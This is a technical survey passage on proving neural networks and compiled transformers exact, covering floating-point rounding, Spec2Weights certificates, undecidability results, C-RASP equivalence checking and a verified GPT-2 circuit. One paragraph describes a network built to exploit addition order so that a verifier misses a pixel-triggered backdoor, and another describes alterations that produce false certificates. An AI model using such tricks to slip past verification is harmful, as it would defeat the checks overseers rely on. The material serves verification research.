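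An induction over a program's steps requires the transformer to get every step right. If it were right 99.99% of the time and errors were independent, a program of 10,000 steps would finish without an error only 37% of the time. dimitrisp's *Can You Train a Computer?* reports a transformer that learned the steps of a simple machine from examples and runs unseen programs with more than 99.5% accuracy, which is impressive for learned weights but not enough for an induction.

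The machine also needs bounded memory so that its state always fits. In Percepta's design, the trace grows with every instruction, so the proof can cover only runs that fit within the transformer's context length, the number of tokens it can handle at once.

Small errors must not build up from step to step. Choosing each token from a fixed list removes small errors in the scores, provided the software always picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling at random. Errors can still build up in a running total, such as the position in the program, which Percepta's heads can compute by averaging all the earlier changes and multiplying by their number. If the computer rounds at every addition, the worst-case error grows with the length of the trace, so the proof would need a length limit or software that keeps the total as an exact whole number.

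The proof must also cover where an answer ends. The arithmetic circuit in Qwen3.5-4B computed all 1,200 test answers correctly, but in seven cases the language model then appended extra digits. For 10 + −8, the circuit wrote 2 and the model appended a 0.

Finally, a valid state must always lead to another valid state. Turkcan specifies that *Loom*'s instructions for indirect reading and writing need an address inside the memory, and that its search instruction needs a value that occurs exactly once. The compiler doesn't check that searched values are unique. A proof would have to exclude programs that break these rules, or show that the compiler never produces them.

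*Loom* comes closest to proving a complete machine step correct. Its memory has a fixed size, each pass through the network executes one instruction, and all 22 instructions use the same subtraction layer. Turkcan proves that this layer is correct for all pairs of numbers of any fixed width if the inputs are exact. Each binary digit of the answer depends only on which of four ranges a whole number falls into, and three threshold tests like the one above identify the range. Turkcan also checked all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers.

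The last layer moves any stored value within 0.1 of +1 or −1 back to exactly +1 or −1. Each step then starts from exact values, as a proof by induction requires. A full proof would also require showing that the error is always below 0.1 before this layer, and that the network reads, decodes, writes and jumps correctly in every valid state. Part of this would be easy if one could prove that an instruction's arithmetic depends only on its type and two 8-bit values, because about 1.4 million checks would then cover every combination.

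Turkcan tested these parts instead, with 42 tests on single instructions, 19 on instructions that write to several places or could interfere with each other, and 50 on compiled C programs. All 111 passed, and the transformer agreed with an ordinary interpreter for the same instructions on every program tested.

*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* goes further in theory, with theorems that give a transformer for any Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) up to a chosen length limit. Evidence that the code builds these transformers correctly still comes from tests. The tests use random machines with few states and short inputs, and compare the generated tokens with the sequence the theory predicts. They leave out machines that run for too long, so they provide the least evidence about long computations.

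None of these projects appears to have completed the induction for the weights and arithmetic that actually run.

### Why not use an ordinary interpreter?

One objection to building interpreters and processors into transformer weights is that ordinary software already does the same work. In the Hacker News discussion *Executing programs inside transformers with exponentially faster inference* (u1hcw9nx, 2026), a commenter describes computation as "easy to hand off to a tool, and arguably more predictable that way". The results in *A CPU Inside an LLM* support this. Calling Python gave the right number in all 1,200 test problems, whereas Granite with built-in arithmetic gave it in 97.08%.

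Tzamos replies that a tool returns only an answer, while the transformer's trace shows every step. But an ordinary interpreter can print a trace too. austegard.com suggests that training is the better reason to run the computation inside the network. Developers can then train other parts of the model through it using gradients, which show how a small change in each value would affect the result. This works only partly with Percepta's lookup, because a small change in the query usually selects the same record, so the gradient gives no information about which address the model should have read.

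*A CPU Inside an LLM* mentions sandboxes that forbid other code and servers that handle many conversations at once. With built-in arithmetic, such a server doesn't have to pause a conversation for a tool call. These are good reasons for particular deployments, but some outside software is still needed. *Loom* needs a loop that keeps running the network until the program stops, and LM² needs a separate program to start the story generator and manage its output.

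Where outside code is allowed, an ordinary interpreter is easier to trust than a compiled one, and developers of the compiled one need the ordinary one anyway as a reference. Chawla and Dhiman similarly accept that, for story generation, a separate small model could run on the same computer, might need fewer resources, and would be easier to update than their generator, which is built into an 18.1-gigabyte file.

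## Spec2Weights, small networks proved exact on a stated domain

Bhattacharjee and colleagues took 15 networks that a language model had written, all much smaller than these built-in processors, and proved 12 of them exact on every input of a stated domain. The proofs hold in the 32-bit arithmetic that the networks actually run in. The 15 are feed-forward, convolutional, recurrent and graph networks, and none is a transformer. The largest has 194,618 weights. The slowest proof took 63 seconds on an ordinary processor.

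For each network, the language model received a plain-language specification and a fixed design, then wrote a short Python program that set every weight without any training data. Tracr does something similar, but here the source is English and the translator is a language model, so the researchers check the finished weights, as a translation validator would.

Of the other three networks, one calculates income tax to within a proven error bound. The other two, a decoder for noisy signals and a motion detector, have no exact answer to match, so the researchers compared them with the best possible statistical rules. For the tic-tac-toe network, one of the 12 called exact, "exact" means that it provably never loses, not that it chooses the same moves as a reference player. Its top scores tied in 33 of 694 positions, so the researchers followed every tied move and found no loss in 1,264 games.

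### How rounding can break a proof

Most proofs about neural networks treat the calculation as exact, although computers round at almost every step. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for cases where this rounding matters. They used MIPVerify, a program that proves whether a small change to an image can change the label a network gives it. From each of two datasets, they took 32 images that MIPVerify had classed as safe and dimmed each one until it barely counted as safe. They then used MIPVerify to find the most dangerous nearby image and added tiny random changes to it.

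They tried this with five standard routines for running the network, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, the network changed its label for an image even though the verifier had ruled that out. Winograd convolution, a fast but less precise routine, accounted for 32 of the 82. The weights were the same throughout, so whether a proof holds can depend on the routine. The dimmed images were at the very edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so the result is little evidence about ordinary images.

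The order of additions can matter much more if somebody designs the network to exploit it. In 64-bit arithmetic, (2^54 − 2^54) + 1 is 1, but (2^54 + 1) − 2^54 is 0, because 2^54 + 1 rounds back to 2^54. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a small network around such a sum. The network adds the 1 last, but the solvers inside MIPVerify added in a different order and lost the 1, so the verifier missed a range of inputs that the network puts in the other class. The researchers then showed how to attach this network to a digit classifier as a backdoor. A slightly bright pixel in the top left corner triggers the backdoor, and the verifier doesn't detect it.

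A verifier that calculates exactly can still wrongly certify a network that makes rounding errors. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a verifier that uses exact fractions and that its developers had formally verified. On ordinary trained models, he found false certificates only for changes to the image tens of thousands of times smaller than the usual test size. At the usual size, his search found no counterexample to any test image's certificate.

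Murray then altered a digit classifier by adding one million to every unit in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect again in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers leave few digits for the small ones. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray's search found a nearby image that the classifier labeled differently. The same alteration produced 204 and 370 such cases on two other datasets.

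So whether a proof can ignore rounding depends on the weights. Compiled and written networks need more care than trained ones, because their makers often use large constants to switch units on and off.

The order of additions isn't fixed in practice either. *TAO* (2025) lists fused operations and scheduling changes among the reasons deployed networks don't always produce identical outputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also mention attacks on verifiers that exploit the order of operations in deployment. A useful proof should hold for every order the software might use.

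### When 32-bit sums are exact in any order

32-bit arithmetic represents every whole number up to 2^24 exactly. The preprint's main theorem extends this to fractions by treating them as whole-number multiples of a suitable unit.

Suppose a network unit receives the inputs 5, 2 and 7, multiplies them by 0.75, −1.5 and 2, and adds the constant 0.25. In quarters, the four terms are 15, −12, 56 and 1, and their absolute values add up to 84. Every partial sum is therefore a whole number of quarters between −84 and 84, whatever order the computer adds the terms in. The format holds all of these exactly, so the computer never rounds and always gets 60 quarters, or 15.

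The theorem requires the absolute values of the terms in each sum to total at most 2^24 grid units, in every layer and for every input in the domain. A grid unit is the fraction used for counting in that layer, which was a quarter in the example. It must be neither too small nor too large for the 32-bit format to represent. If these conditions hold, the 32-bit network gives exactly the same outputs as the same network calculated in fractions, regardless of the order of addition.

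A small final result doesn't guarantee that the arithmetic is exact. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 1, but evaluating it from left to right in 32-bit floating point gives 0. The absolute values of its terms add up to about twice the limit of 2^24.

Running a network on every input proves that it is right on that machine with that order of additions. The theorem extends the result of a single such run to every order.

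The written networks stay well below the limit. In a network that performs five operations on pairs of 8-bit numbers, the largest total is 1,279, and the researchers checked all 327,680 inputs in 4.5 seconds. The calendar network reaches about 1.3 million, or 8% of the limit. A third network routes internet addresses to one of several ports. Its weights use only 20 of the 32 bits in an address, and none of its routes depends on the other 12, so the researchers needed about a million runs to cover all 4.3 billion addresses.

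Jia and Rinard had suggested a similar remedy of restricting weights and values to multiples of fixed steps so that software can round away any errors. The written networks meet a condition like this with almost no extra effort, because the language model tends to use small whole numbers and short binary fractions.

Several common settings make the theorem inapplicable:

- TF32, a mode of some graphics chips that shortens numbers before multiplying them
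- automatic conversion to one of the 16-bit formats
- "fast math" options that let the software regroup calculations in lower precision
- Winograd and FFT convolution, which calculate different intermediate values from the ones the theorem covers

A network may still be correct under these settings, but the proof no longer guarantees it. Someone who turns one on to save time may not realise this, since the weights don't change.

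### A safety margin for other weights

The theorem doesn't help with a weight of 0.01, which has no finite binary expansion. The nearest 32-bit number is a fraction with a huge denominator, so the total in grid units is enormous. For such networks, Spec2Weights calculates how large the rounding error could be and compares it with the error the network can tolerate.

They carry an error bound from layer to layer. Write h for the exact inputs to a layer, W for its weights, b for its constants, and n for the number of terms in each sum, including the constant. The new bound is

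|W| × old bound + γ × (|W| × (|h| + old bound) + |b|),

where γ is very slightly more than n/2^24. The first part is the error from earlier layers, magnified by the weights. The second is the new rounding error, which grows with the number and size of the terms. If the exact output is further from the decision threshold than the final bound, rounding can't change the answer in any order.

For example, one network reads Roman numerals. Its last layer adds 33 terms, and software then rounds the result to the nearest whole number, which gives the right answer if the error is below 0.5. For 3,999, the terms add up to about 3,999, so the rounding error from the addition is at most about 33 × 3,999 / 2^24, or 0.008. The full calculation, which also covers the small error in the stored weights, gives an error of at most 0.0088 for any numeral.

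The tax network shows how a careless constant can weaken a guarantee. In exact arithmetic, the network is within 2.1 cents of the 2024 US tax schedule for all incomes up to $2 million. After adding the rounding bound, the researchers can guarantee only that the error is at most $1.90 for single filers and $1.84 for joint filers. When they ran the network on every whole-dollar income, using the order of additions that PyTorch happened to choose, the error never exceeded 18 cents. The guarantee is about ten times looser because it also covers incomes between whole dollars and every other order of additions.

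Most of the loss comes from how the network switches between single and joint filers. It measures income in hundreds of thousands of dollars. The first layer subtracts 30 from every unit, and the network then adds the 30 back only for units that belong to the right filing status. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.0000019 apart, which is 19 cents of income. This is a mild, unintentional version of Murray's alteration.

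The same switch limits the network's range. The −30 stands for $3 million, so a very high income can turn on the units for the wrong filing status. For single filers, this starts at $3,029,200, which is $3 million plus the standard deduction for joint filers. The researchers derived that figure from the weights before testing it.

### Ten quadrillion card numbers in 145 cases

The Luhn check, a checksum for card numbers, doubles every second digit, replaces any result above 9 with the sum of its two digits, and accepts the number if all the digits then sum to a multiple of ten.

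In this network, every hidden unit adds up one number for each digit of the card. The researchers therefore process the digits from left to right, recording every unit's running total and the correct checksum so far. If two partial card numbers produce the same record, any further digits affect both in the same way, so the researchers keep only one. After sixteen digits, 145 records remain, as expected, because each digit contributes between 0 and 9 and the total therefore lies between 0 and 144. Checking the network's answer for each record takes about a tenth of a second and covers all 10^16 card numbers.

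After training on about ten million card numbers, the same network got around 50% correct, which is no better than guessing. Knowing any fifteen of the sixteen digits of a uniformly random number does not change the probability that it is valid, so there is no partial pattern to learn from.

The written Sudoku network decides whether a completed grid is valid, and there are 9^81 ways to fill the grid, too many to check individually. The researchers instead compared the network's weights one by one with a simple pattern and proved by counting that the pattern gives the right answer. They also trained the same design on examples, and each of the final networks got all 12,000 test grids right. A test would not have distinguished the trained networks from the written one, but only the written one has a proof that covers untested grids.

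One network detects when a chess king is in check, and the SMT solver Z3 proved it exact separately for each square the king might stand on. Another network translates genes into proteins, and a search found that its memory can be in only three states. DNA has 64 three-letter words, so checking the network's next step for all 192 pairs of state and word covers strings of any length.

Checking networks of this general kind is very hard in the worst case, even if every weight is −1, 0 or 1. These checks were fast because the language model had built the networks from a few simple parts. A compiler could also choose constructions that are easy to check, even if they need more units.

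### Graphs of any size

The shortest-path network works on graphs, which are sets of points joined by edges. Each point stores a number c that measures how close it is to the starting point. Initially, c is 4,096 at the starting point and 0 everywhere else. In each round, the network updates every point by subtracting the length of the connecting edge from each neighbour's c and keeping the largest result if it is higher than the point's own c. If the starting point has an edge of length 3 to A, and A has an edge of length 2 to B, then A gets 4,093 in the first round and B gets 4,091 in the second. The network outputs 4,096 − 4,091 = 5 as the distance to B.

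To prove this for all graphs, Spec2Weights first checks that the network's weights implement "keep the larger of the two" for every pair of values that can occur. Edge lengths are whole numbers from 1 to 5, so there are about 16.8 million pairs. The rest of the proof is by induction: if every point holds the right value after t rounds, the checked rule gives it the right value after t + 1. In a graph with n points, every shortest path has reached its end after at least n − 1 rounds. The largest sum is 8,197, so 32-bit arithmetic is exact.

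The proof also shows where the network starts giving wrong answers. Since c can't fall below 0, the network reports every distance above 4,096 as 4,096. On a chain of edges of length 5, the network is right up to the 819th point after the start, at distance 4,095, and makes its first error at the 820th, at distance 4,100. With edges of length 1, the first error is at distance 4,097. Both predictions held when the researchers ran the network.

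It had passed every test on graphs of up to 200 points. More such tests would not have revealed the limit, because a shortest path in a graph of 200 points has at most 199 edges and a length of at most 995.

The network fails at the first step in half precision because that format holds only even numbers between 2,048 and 4,096. The result of 4,096 − 5 therefore rounds to 4,092, and an edge of length 5 appears to have length 4.

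A maze network has a similar proof, based on 80 possible situations of a single cell and its neighbours. The network is correct on grids of any size if it runs for more steps than the longest distance but no more than about 1.39 million. In a test corridor, it first made an error after 684 steps in half precision and after 88 in bfloat16.

### Silent failures and guards

A network's output doesn't show whether the input was outside its domain, so the researchers give each network a guard, a check that the surrounding software can run with little compute.

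| Network | Proved for | Outside that domain | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Real dates from 1600 to 2399 | Some weekday | Validate the date |
| Roman numerals | Correctly written numerals up to 3,999 | A value from adding up the symbols | Check the form of the numeral |
| Sudoku | Completed grids | Calls an unfinished grid invalid | Count the filled cells |
| Tax | Incomes up to $2 million | The error grows | Flag higher incomes |
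| Chess | One white king, kings not adjacent, one piece per square | May report a false check | Check the position |
| Shortest paths | Edge lengths 1 to 5, enough rounds, distances up to 4,096 | Longer distances appear as 4,096 | Flag an answer of 4,096 |
| Gene translation | The letters A, C, G and T | Treats unknown letters as outside a gene | Check the letters |

Most of these guards inspect the input, but the one for shortest paths inspects the output, so nobody has to know the distance in advance. It raises a false alarm when the distance really is 4,096, and it catches only one of the ways to leave the domain. If the software runs too few rounds, a point can get a distance that is too long but still below 4,096, which the guard misses. Somebody also has to check the edge lengths and the number of rounds.

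The domains of the checksum, routing and arithmetic networks contain every input that the format allows, so correctly formatted inputs need no further guard. Because this is the safest arrangement, a compiler that can choose between a guarded network proved on a narrow domain and a slightly larger network with a complete domain should usually choose the larger one.

The certificate also stops applying once anyone changes the weights. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), language models wrote networks that play unpublished games, and a single standard training update destroyed most of one network's success. That network had no certificate, but the result suggests that training could damage proved weights too, so anyone who puts them into a larger model and continues training has to keep them frozen.

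### Faults that random tests miss

The researchers made 200 changes to each of the four networks, each time setting one weight to zero, raising or lowering it by 1, or reversing its sign. Random tests missed 42 of the 567 harmful changes, and those 42 were spread very unevenly over the networks.

| Network | Harmful changes | Missed by 20,000 random tests |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 186 | 0 |
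| Calendar | 172 | 1 |
| Routing | 158 | 29 |
| Card-number checksum | 51 | 12 |

Most weights in the arithmetic network affect a large share of inputs, so a fault shows up quickly, but a weight in the routing network may matter for only one route. A route that fixes all 20 relevant digits applies to about one address in a million, and a test of 20,000 random addresses has a 98% chance of missing it. A tester who knows the routing table could instead try one address for each route.

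Faults in the checksum network can be much rarer. A network can recognise a total S of exactly 10 with three units, since

relu(S − 9) − 2 × relu(S − 10) + relu(S − 11)

is 1 when S is 10 and 0 for every other whole number. To recognise 140, it needs a unit that stays off until S reaches 140. If the weight on that unit's output is wrong, the fault can affect only card numbers with a total of at least 140, and there are just 4,845 of those among the 10^16. The chance that 20,000 random tests include one is about one in 100 million. Here too, testers who know how the network works can do far better by choosing one card number for each possible total.

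### Thirty new specifications

The researchers chose the 15 original networks from earlier work in their own laboratory, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a language model gets the weights right. For a fairer test, they generated 30 new specifications with random details: ten check-digit schemes, ten routing tables, five calendars and five tax schedules. They gave each specification to a fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5. The session could use Python to build the weights but not to run the network, and only its first submission counted.

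All 25 check-digit, routing and calendar networks were exact in any order of additions. In one run, the five tax networks were within 11 cents at every whole dollar, which met the $1 tolerance the researchers had set beforehand, but none was exact to the cent. Only one of the tax networks had a proven error bound below $1 for every order of additions. So 25 of the 30 networks pass if exactness is required, and all 30 pass if the tax networks are allowed the $1 tolerance.

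If the 30 attempts were independent, 25 successes would mean a true success rate of at least 68% at 95% confidence. They aren't fully independent, because the specifications come from only four families and the model's solutions were often alike. The prompt also gave "a per-digit table or an offset" as an example of permitted arithmetic, which hints at a good construction.

Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, passed 23 of the 30 by the tolerant standard. It passed 25 when it had a larger reasoning budget and could run its script to find bugs. Most of its failures were on calendars, where it passed none in the first attempt and one in the second.

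### What the certificates depend on

The certificates depend on the checker and the reference, and neither was fully independent of the session that wrote the networks. Another session of the same model family, under human direction, wrote the specifications, the scoring program and the reference solutions. If both sessions misread a rule in the same way, an incorrect network would pass. The random tables make it hard to pass by remembering an answer, but they don't protect against a shared misunderstanding, such as of how a tax credit phases out.

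The researchers found several mistakes in their earlier notes. They had tested the chess network on random positions, many of them illegal, and had taken the tax figures from memory. They later tested legal positions and confirmed that the tax figures matched the official ones. The proofs of the theorems are on paper, and nobody has proved the Python checking programs correct. The researchers promise to publish the weights and code so that anyone can repeat the checks.

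Spec2Weights also reports that a prediction was written in a local log before each experiment. No outside party recorded the dates, so readers cannot verify that the predictions came first. The log contains some embarrassing misses. One entry predicted that the values in the calendar network would stay below 1,024, and they reached 1.3 million. A doctored log would probably look better, so the misses are weak evidence that the log is genuine. The order matters little for the certificates, since the limits at 4,096 and $3,029,200 follow from the weights whether or not anyone predicted them.

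### What a transformer would add

Softmax is the first obstacle to certifying a transformer this way. Its exponentials are almost never short binary fractions, so the theorem about exact sums stops applying at the first attention layer.

A head that copies from one position is an exception. A 32-bit softmax can do this exactly if every other position's weight rounds to zero, and the theorem could then continue into the next layer. Every other score would have to be more than about 104 lower, but Tracr's default gap is only 100. This leaves weights of about 3.7 × 10^−44, which the format can still represent, so a head that should copy a 0 may output a tiny number instead. A proof with an error margin could easily allow for that error, but the simpler theorem couldn't.

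Exponentials also come from software libraries, which may round them differently, so a proof would need a guaranteed error bound for the particular library used. Murray proves his rounding bounds in the proof assistant Rocq, but only for networks whose activation functions cause no rounding. That excludes smooth functions such as the sigmoid, and softmax poses the same problem.

Layer normalisation causes a similar problem. A common version divides all the values at a position by the square root of their average square. For the values 3 and 4, this is the square root of 12.5, so neither result is on the grid. A small error in one value also affects all the others, because it changes the divisor. A designer could keep every value at +1 or −1 so that the average square is always 1. But most software adds a small constant before taking the root, to avoid dividing by zero. If the constant is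 0.00001, each 1 becomes about 0.999995, and a later layer has to restore it. Tracr avoids these problems by leaving normalisation out, but someone who compiles a program into an existing language model usually can't remove it.

The general error bounds get weaker as inputs get longer. In Tracr's counting program, a head outputs 1/k, where k is one more than the count. The relative error of this output must stay below about 1/(2k) for k to be distinguishable from k + 1. For an input of n symbols, softmax adds n terms and the head then averages n values, so the general bound on the relative error is about 2n/2^24. If all the symbols are the same, k is about n, and the bound is good enough only while 2n/2^24 is less than 1/(2n), which holds up to about 2,000 symbols.

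Analyzing this particular head gives a far better result. All the matching positions tie for the highest score, so each contributes exactly 1 to the total. The other positions contribute so little that their values disappear when the software adds them to 1. The total is therefore exactly the whole number k, whatever the order of addition, and the only rounding happens in the division. This is the best case described earlier, in which the head can distinguish counts into the millions. The result depends on the software, though. Fused attention processes a long input in blocks and rescales its earlier sums whenever it meets a higher score, so a proof would have to account for those steps as well.

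The argument that reduced card numbers to 145 cases also works here, provided the sums don't depend on the order of the letters. There are 26^1000 strings of 1,000 letters, but the output at each position depends only on how many positions hold the same letter and how many hold a different one. For strings of up to 1,000 letters, there are 500,500 such pairs of counts, or about 13 million cases when checking each of the 26 letters separately.

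Most programs have less symmetry. When one head looks up a position that another head has calculated, the arrangement of the symbols matters, and the number of cases can grow as fast as the number of inputs.

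## C-RASP and GPT-2 circuits, where solvers prove claims about transformers

A better checker can't always keep the number of cases in a proof small. For some classes of transformer, no program can decide in every case whether a network matches its reference evaluator, however long it runs. Researchers have still proved claims about particular transformers by comparing programs instead of weights, rebuilding part of a network so that a solver could handle it, or proving a minimum accuracy instead of a complete match.

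### When no method can decide

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that, for a certain class of transformers that accept or reject their input, it is undecidable whether a given transformer accepts at least one input. This means that no program can answer the question correctly for every transformer in the class. Checking whether a transformer is equivalent to its reference evaluator is at least as hard, because if the evaluator rejects every input, the two are equivalent only if the transformer accepts none.

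The proof uses tiling puzzles. Each puzzle has a set of tiles and rules about which tiles may be neighbours. A solution is a triangle of tiles that follows these rules and begins and ends with given tiles. The triangle can be any size, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. No algorithm can determine for every such puzzle whether a solution exists. For each puzzle, Sälzer and colleagues construct a four-layer transformer that reads the triangle as one long string. Its attention heads fetch each tile's neighbours, its feed-forward layers check the rules, and it accepts only correct solutions. A method that could always determine whether such a transformer accepts at least one input could therefore determine whether any given puzzle has a solution, so no such method exists.

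The theorem assumes hard attention, strings of unlimited length and exact numbers. It also holds for rounded numbers if the number of digits grows with the logarithm of the string's length. Real hardware has a fixed number of digits, which makes the question decidable. A transformer with fixed precision can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so if it accepts any string, it also accepts one below a length that can be calculated in advance. A checker could in principle try every string up to that length. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether their undecidability result also holds for softmax.

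The strings can be far too long to try, though. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers whose hard attention picks the leftmost or rightmost of several equally good matches. It shows that a fairly small one can count from 0 to 2^(2^N), and that its shortest accepted string can be about that long. For N = 6, this is 2^64, or about 18 quintillion symbols. A tester who compared such a transformer with an evaluator that rejects everything would never find a mismatch. Under standard assumptions about computation, checking equivalence takes time doubly exponential in the transformer's size in the worst case.

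A compiled transformer usually has a maximum input length, so running every possible input would determine whether it always matches its reference evaluator. But raising the histogram task's limit from seven symbols to 20 would increase the number of inputs from 335,922 to about 4.4 × 10^15. Running them all at a million per second would take about 139 years. Sälzer and colleagues prove that even with a length limit, deciding whether a transformer accepts any input at all is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

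These are worst cases, and a particular transformer may be much easier to check.

### Balanced brackets in C-RASP

C-RASP is a variant of RASP based on counting. Jiang and colleagues developed the first automatic method for comparing C-RASP programs on strings of every length.

A C-RASP program evaluates its rules at each position of a string, and the last rule gives the answer at the last position. The expression #x counts how often x has been true up to and including the current position. The following program accepts strings of balanced brackets, such as [[][]]:

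```
CL = #[
CR = #]
V  = CL < CR
D  = (#V = 0) and (CL = CR)
```

CL and CR count the opening and closing brackets. V is true wherever more brackets have closed than opened. D accepts the string if this has never happened and the two totals are equal. On []][ the rules give:

| Symbol | CL | CR | V | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| ] | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| ] | 1 | 2 | yes | no |
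| [ | 2 | 2 | no | no |

The totals are equal at the end, but the program rejects the string because V was true at the third symbol.

### How Kind 2 compares two programs

Jiang and colleagues translate C-RASP into Lustre, a language for control software in which every variable is a stream of values, one per time step. The count of opening brackets becomes

```
Nl = if I = 0 then 1 else 0;
Cl = (0 -> pre(Cl)) + Nl;
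```

Here `I` is the current input, with 0 for an opening bracket, and `pre(Cl)` is the previous value of `Cl`. The arrow supplies a 0 at the first step, when there is no previous value. Each new count depends only on the previous count and the current symbol, so the translation does not limit the length of the string.

To compare two programs, the researchers feed both the same stream and state that whenever the string ends, either both accept it or both reject it. They pass this statement to Kind 2, a model checker, which tries to prove a property for every possible run of a system. Kind 2 uses SMT solvers to look for a proof by induction or a counterexample.

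Suppose another bracket program replaces CL < CR with CL + 1 ≤ CR. The two conditions are equivalent for whole numbers. All the counts in the two programs match at the start, and if they match after some number of symbols, they still match after the next one, whichever bracket it is. The programs are therefore equivalent on strings of every length. If the second program instead drops V and only compares the totals, ][ is a counterexample to equivalence.

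Other differences are much harder to find. A program with the extra condition CL ≤ 1,000 agrees with the original on every string of up to 2,001 symbols. A balanced string of 2,002 symbols contains 1,001 opening brackets, so the modified program wrongly rejects it. A search that extends the string one symbol at a time might run out of time before reaching this length.

No tool can decide whether every pair of C-RASP programs is equivalent, because even whether a single program gives the same answer for all strings is undecidable. Kind 2 may therefore reach its time limit without an answer, which is evidence neither for nor against equivalence.

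### Fifteen successes in 18 benchmarks

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 18 sets of strings by trying to shorten a given C-RASP program without changing its answers. A random search proposed programs, and Kind 2 compared them with the original. Whenever Kind 2 found a string on which the two programs' answers differed, they added that string to the search's examples.

With a limit of 300 seconds, 15 of the 18 benchmarks yielded a proved program. Kind 2 took 10 to 91 seconds in total for each of these, over 4 to 27 rounds. The bracket program took 42 seconds of checking and 28 of searching. The three failures were larger versions of benchmarks that succeeded or nearly succeeded, including the nested patterns D₃ and D₁₂.

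In a harder task, the search had to find a program that fitted 1,000 labelled examples and accepted only strings that a given specification allowed. The search succeeded for 11 of the 18, and the brackets were among the failures.

When run on examples alone, the search produced a program for a pattern called D₂ that was right on all of the roughly 200 held-out strings but wrong on two of the 800 strings used to build it. Ordinary transformers trained on similar tasks sometimes did far worse on longer strings. On one copying task, a transformer scored 100% on strings of up to 50 symbols, 32.6% on strings of 51 to 100, and 0% on strings of 101 to 150. A proof by induction over all string lengths rules out such failures for the program.

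The proof still depends on the reference being right. Jiang and colleagues describe their Majority benchmark as strings with at least as many a's as b's, but the program they print accepts strings with at most as many a's as b's. Their Existential program looks for a b instead of an a. These may be misprints, but if somebody used either program as a reference, Kind 2 would correctly prove equivalence to the wrong program. The translation also numbers positions from 0, whereas the definition of C-RASP numbers them from 1. The printed program for strings of even length works only if counting starts at 0.

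### Carrying the proof over to weights

None of these proofs involves a transformer's weights. To apply one to a transformer, someone would also have to prove that the transformer gives the same answers as the C-RASP program. Together, the two proofs would show that the transformer matches the reference.

Andy Yang and David Chiang described how to compile C-RASP's counting operations into a softmax transformer. The transformer's attention heads compute the fraction of positions where a condition holds, so rounding limits the input length, as it does in Tracr's counting program.

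In a string of 256 copies of [] followed by ][, the first 513 symbols contain 256 opening and 257 closing brackets, so the program detects a violation. A transformer that stores the fractions of opening and closing brackets separately has 256/513 and 257/513, or about 0.499 and 0.501. In bfloat16, both round to 0.5, so the transformer misses the violation. Because the totals are equal at the end, it accepts a string that the program rejects. Averaging +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one avoids this tie, but a proof would have to cover whichever design the compiler uses. The combined result would then hold only up to a stated length and in a stated arithmetic, even though the comparison of the two programs covers every length.

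Getting from trained weights to a C-RASP program is harder still. Jiang and colleagues say that existing translations work only for idealised transformers, so they search for programs directly. C-RASP provably can't express parity, the task that ALTA's loop solves, and the search never got more than about 83% of the training examples right.

### A quote-closing circuit at GPT-2 scale

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, works with actual weights. He trained a network the size of the smallest GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and then changed it until a checker could handle one small part. That part chooses a single or double closing quotation mark to match the opening one.

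Softmax and layer normalisation are the two main obstacles to exact proofs about transformers, and Somani replaced both. He replaced softmax with sparsemax, which also turns scores into weights that add up to one but needs no exponentials and can give a weight of exactly zero. Over 5,000 further training steps, he replaced all 25 normalisation layers with fixed scaling, which he could merge into neighbouring layers. This raised the model's loss (its prediction error on ordinary text) only slightly, from 3.1969 to 3.2056.

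He then looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that can do the task when all other connections are set to zero. Several circuits were right on every prompt used to find them but failed on some new ones. For the related task of matching brackets, one circuit got 247 of 256 new prompts right. A circuit selected on twice as many prompts got 255 of 256. The next circuit got all 512 new prompts right, but it needed 340 connections and all 144 attention heads. The best quote circuit had 17 connections and missed one prompt in 512.

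After these failures, Somani built a circuit he could check. He replaced two attention heads with short programs that choose positions based on the words and their order. This removes the query-key multiplication, which is difficult for solvers. The replacement needed further training, but when he trained the whole model, it learned to do the task without the programs. So he froze every other weight and trained only the matrices that carry information through the two program heads.

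One of the heads turned out to be unnecessary. The final circuit has three connections: from the input embedding to the first feed-forward layer, from there to the remaining program head, and from that head to the output scores.

For each of 1,280 fixed prompts, the program determines where the head looks, and each feed-forward unit is on one known side of its threshold. The whole circuit then reduces to arithmetic on exact fractions. Somani proved that:

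- The circuit chooses the correct quotation mark for every prompt.
- Changes to the text that shouldn't affect the choice don't affect it.
- Removing any of the three connections changes the choice on 640 prompts.
- Changing every number in the final internal vector by up to 0.01 never changes the choice.

The complete check took 66.61 seconds. An earlier, more general encoding needed about 494 seconds to set up a single prompt.

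Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would have been enough to check its choices. The last claim needs an argument, because there are infinitely many possible changes. The gap between the two quotation marks' scores is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final vector. If each number changes by at most ε, the gap can shrink by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With weights of 2 and −1 and ε = 0.01, for example, it can shrink by at most 0.03. If the gap for every prompt is larger than the most it can shrink, no allowed change can reverse the choice. Somani calculated the largest change permitted for each prompt, and the smallest of these limits was 0.01515.

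### A choice between two symbols

Somani's central claim is that the circuit makes "the same projected task decision" as a reference program. "Projected" means that he compares only the scores of the two quotation marks, so the proof doesn't cover the tens of thousands of other symbols that the model could output. If a double quotation mark scores 4, a single one 3 and the word "and" 9, the circuit counts as correctly choosing the double mark, although a user of the language model would see "and".

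The claim also depends on which object he verified.

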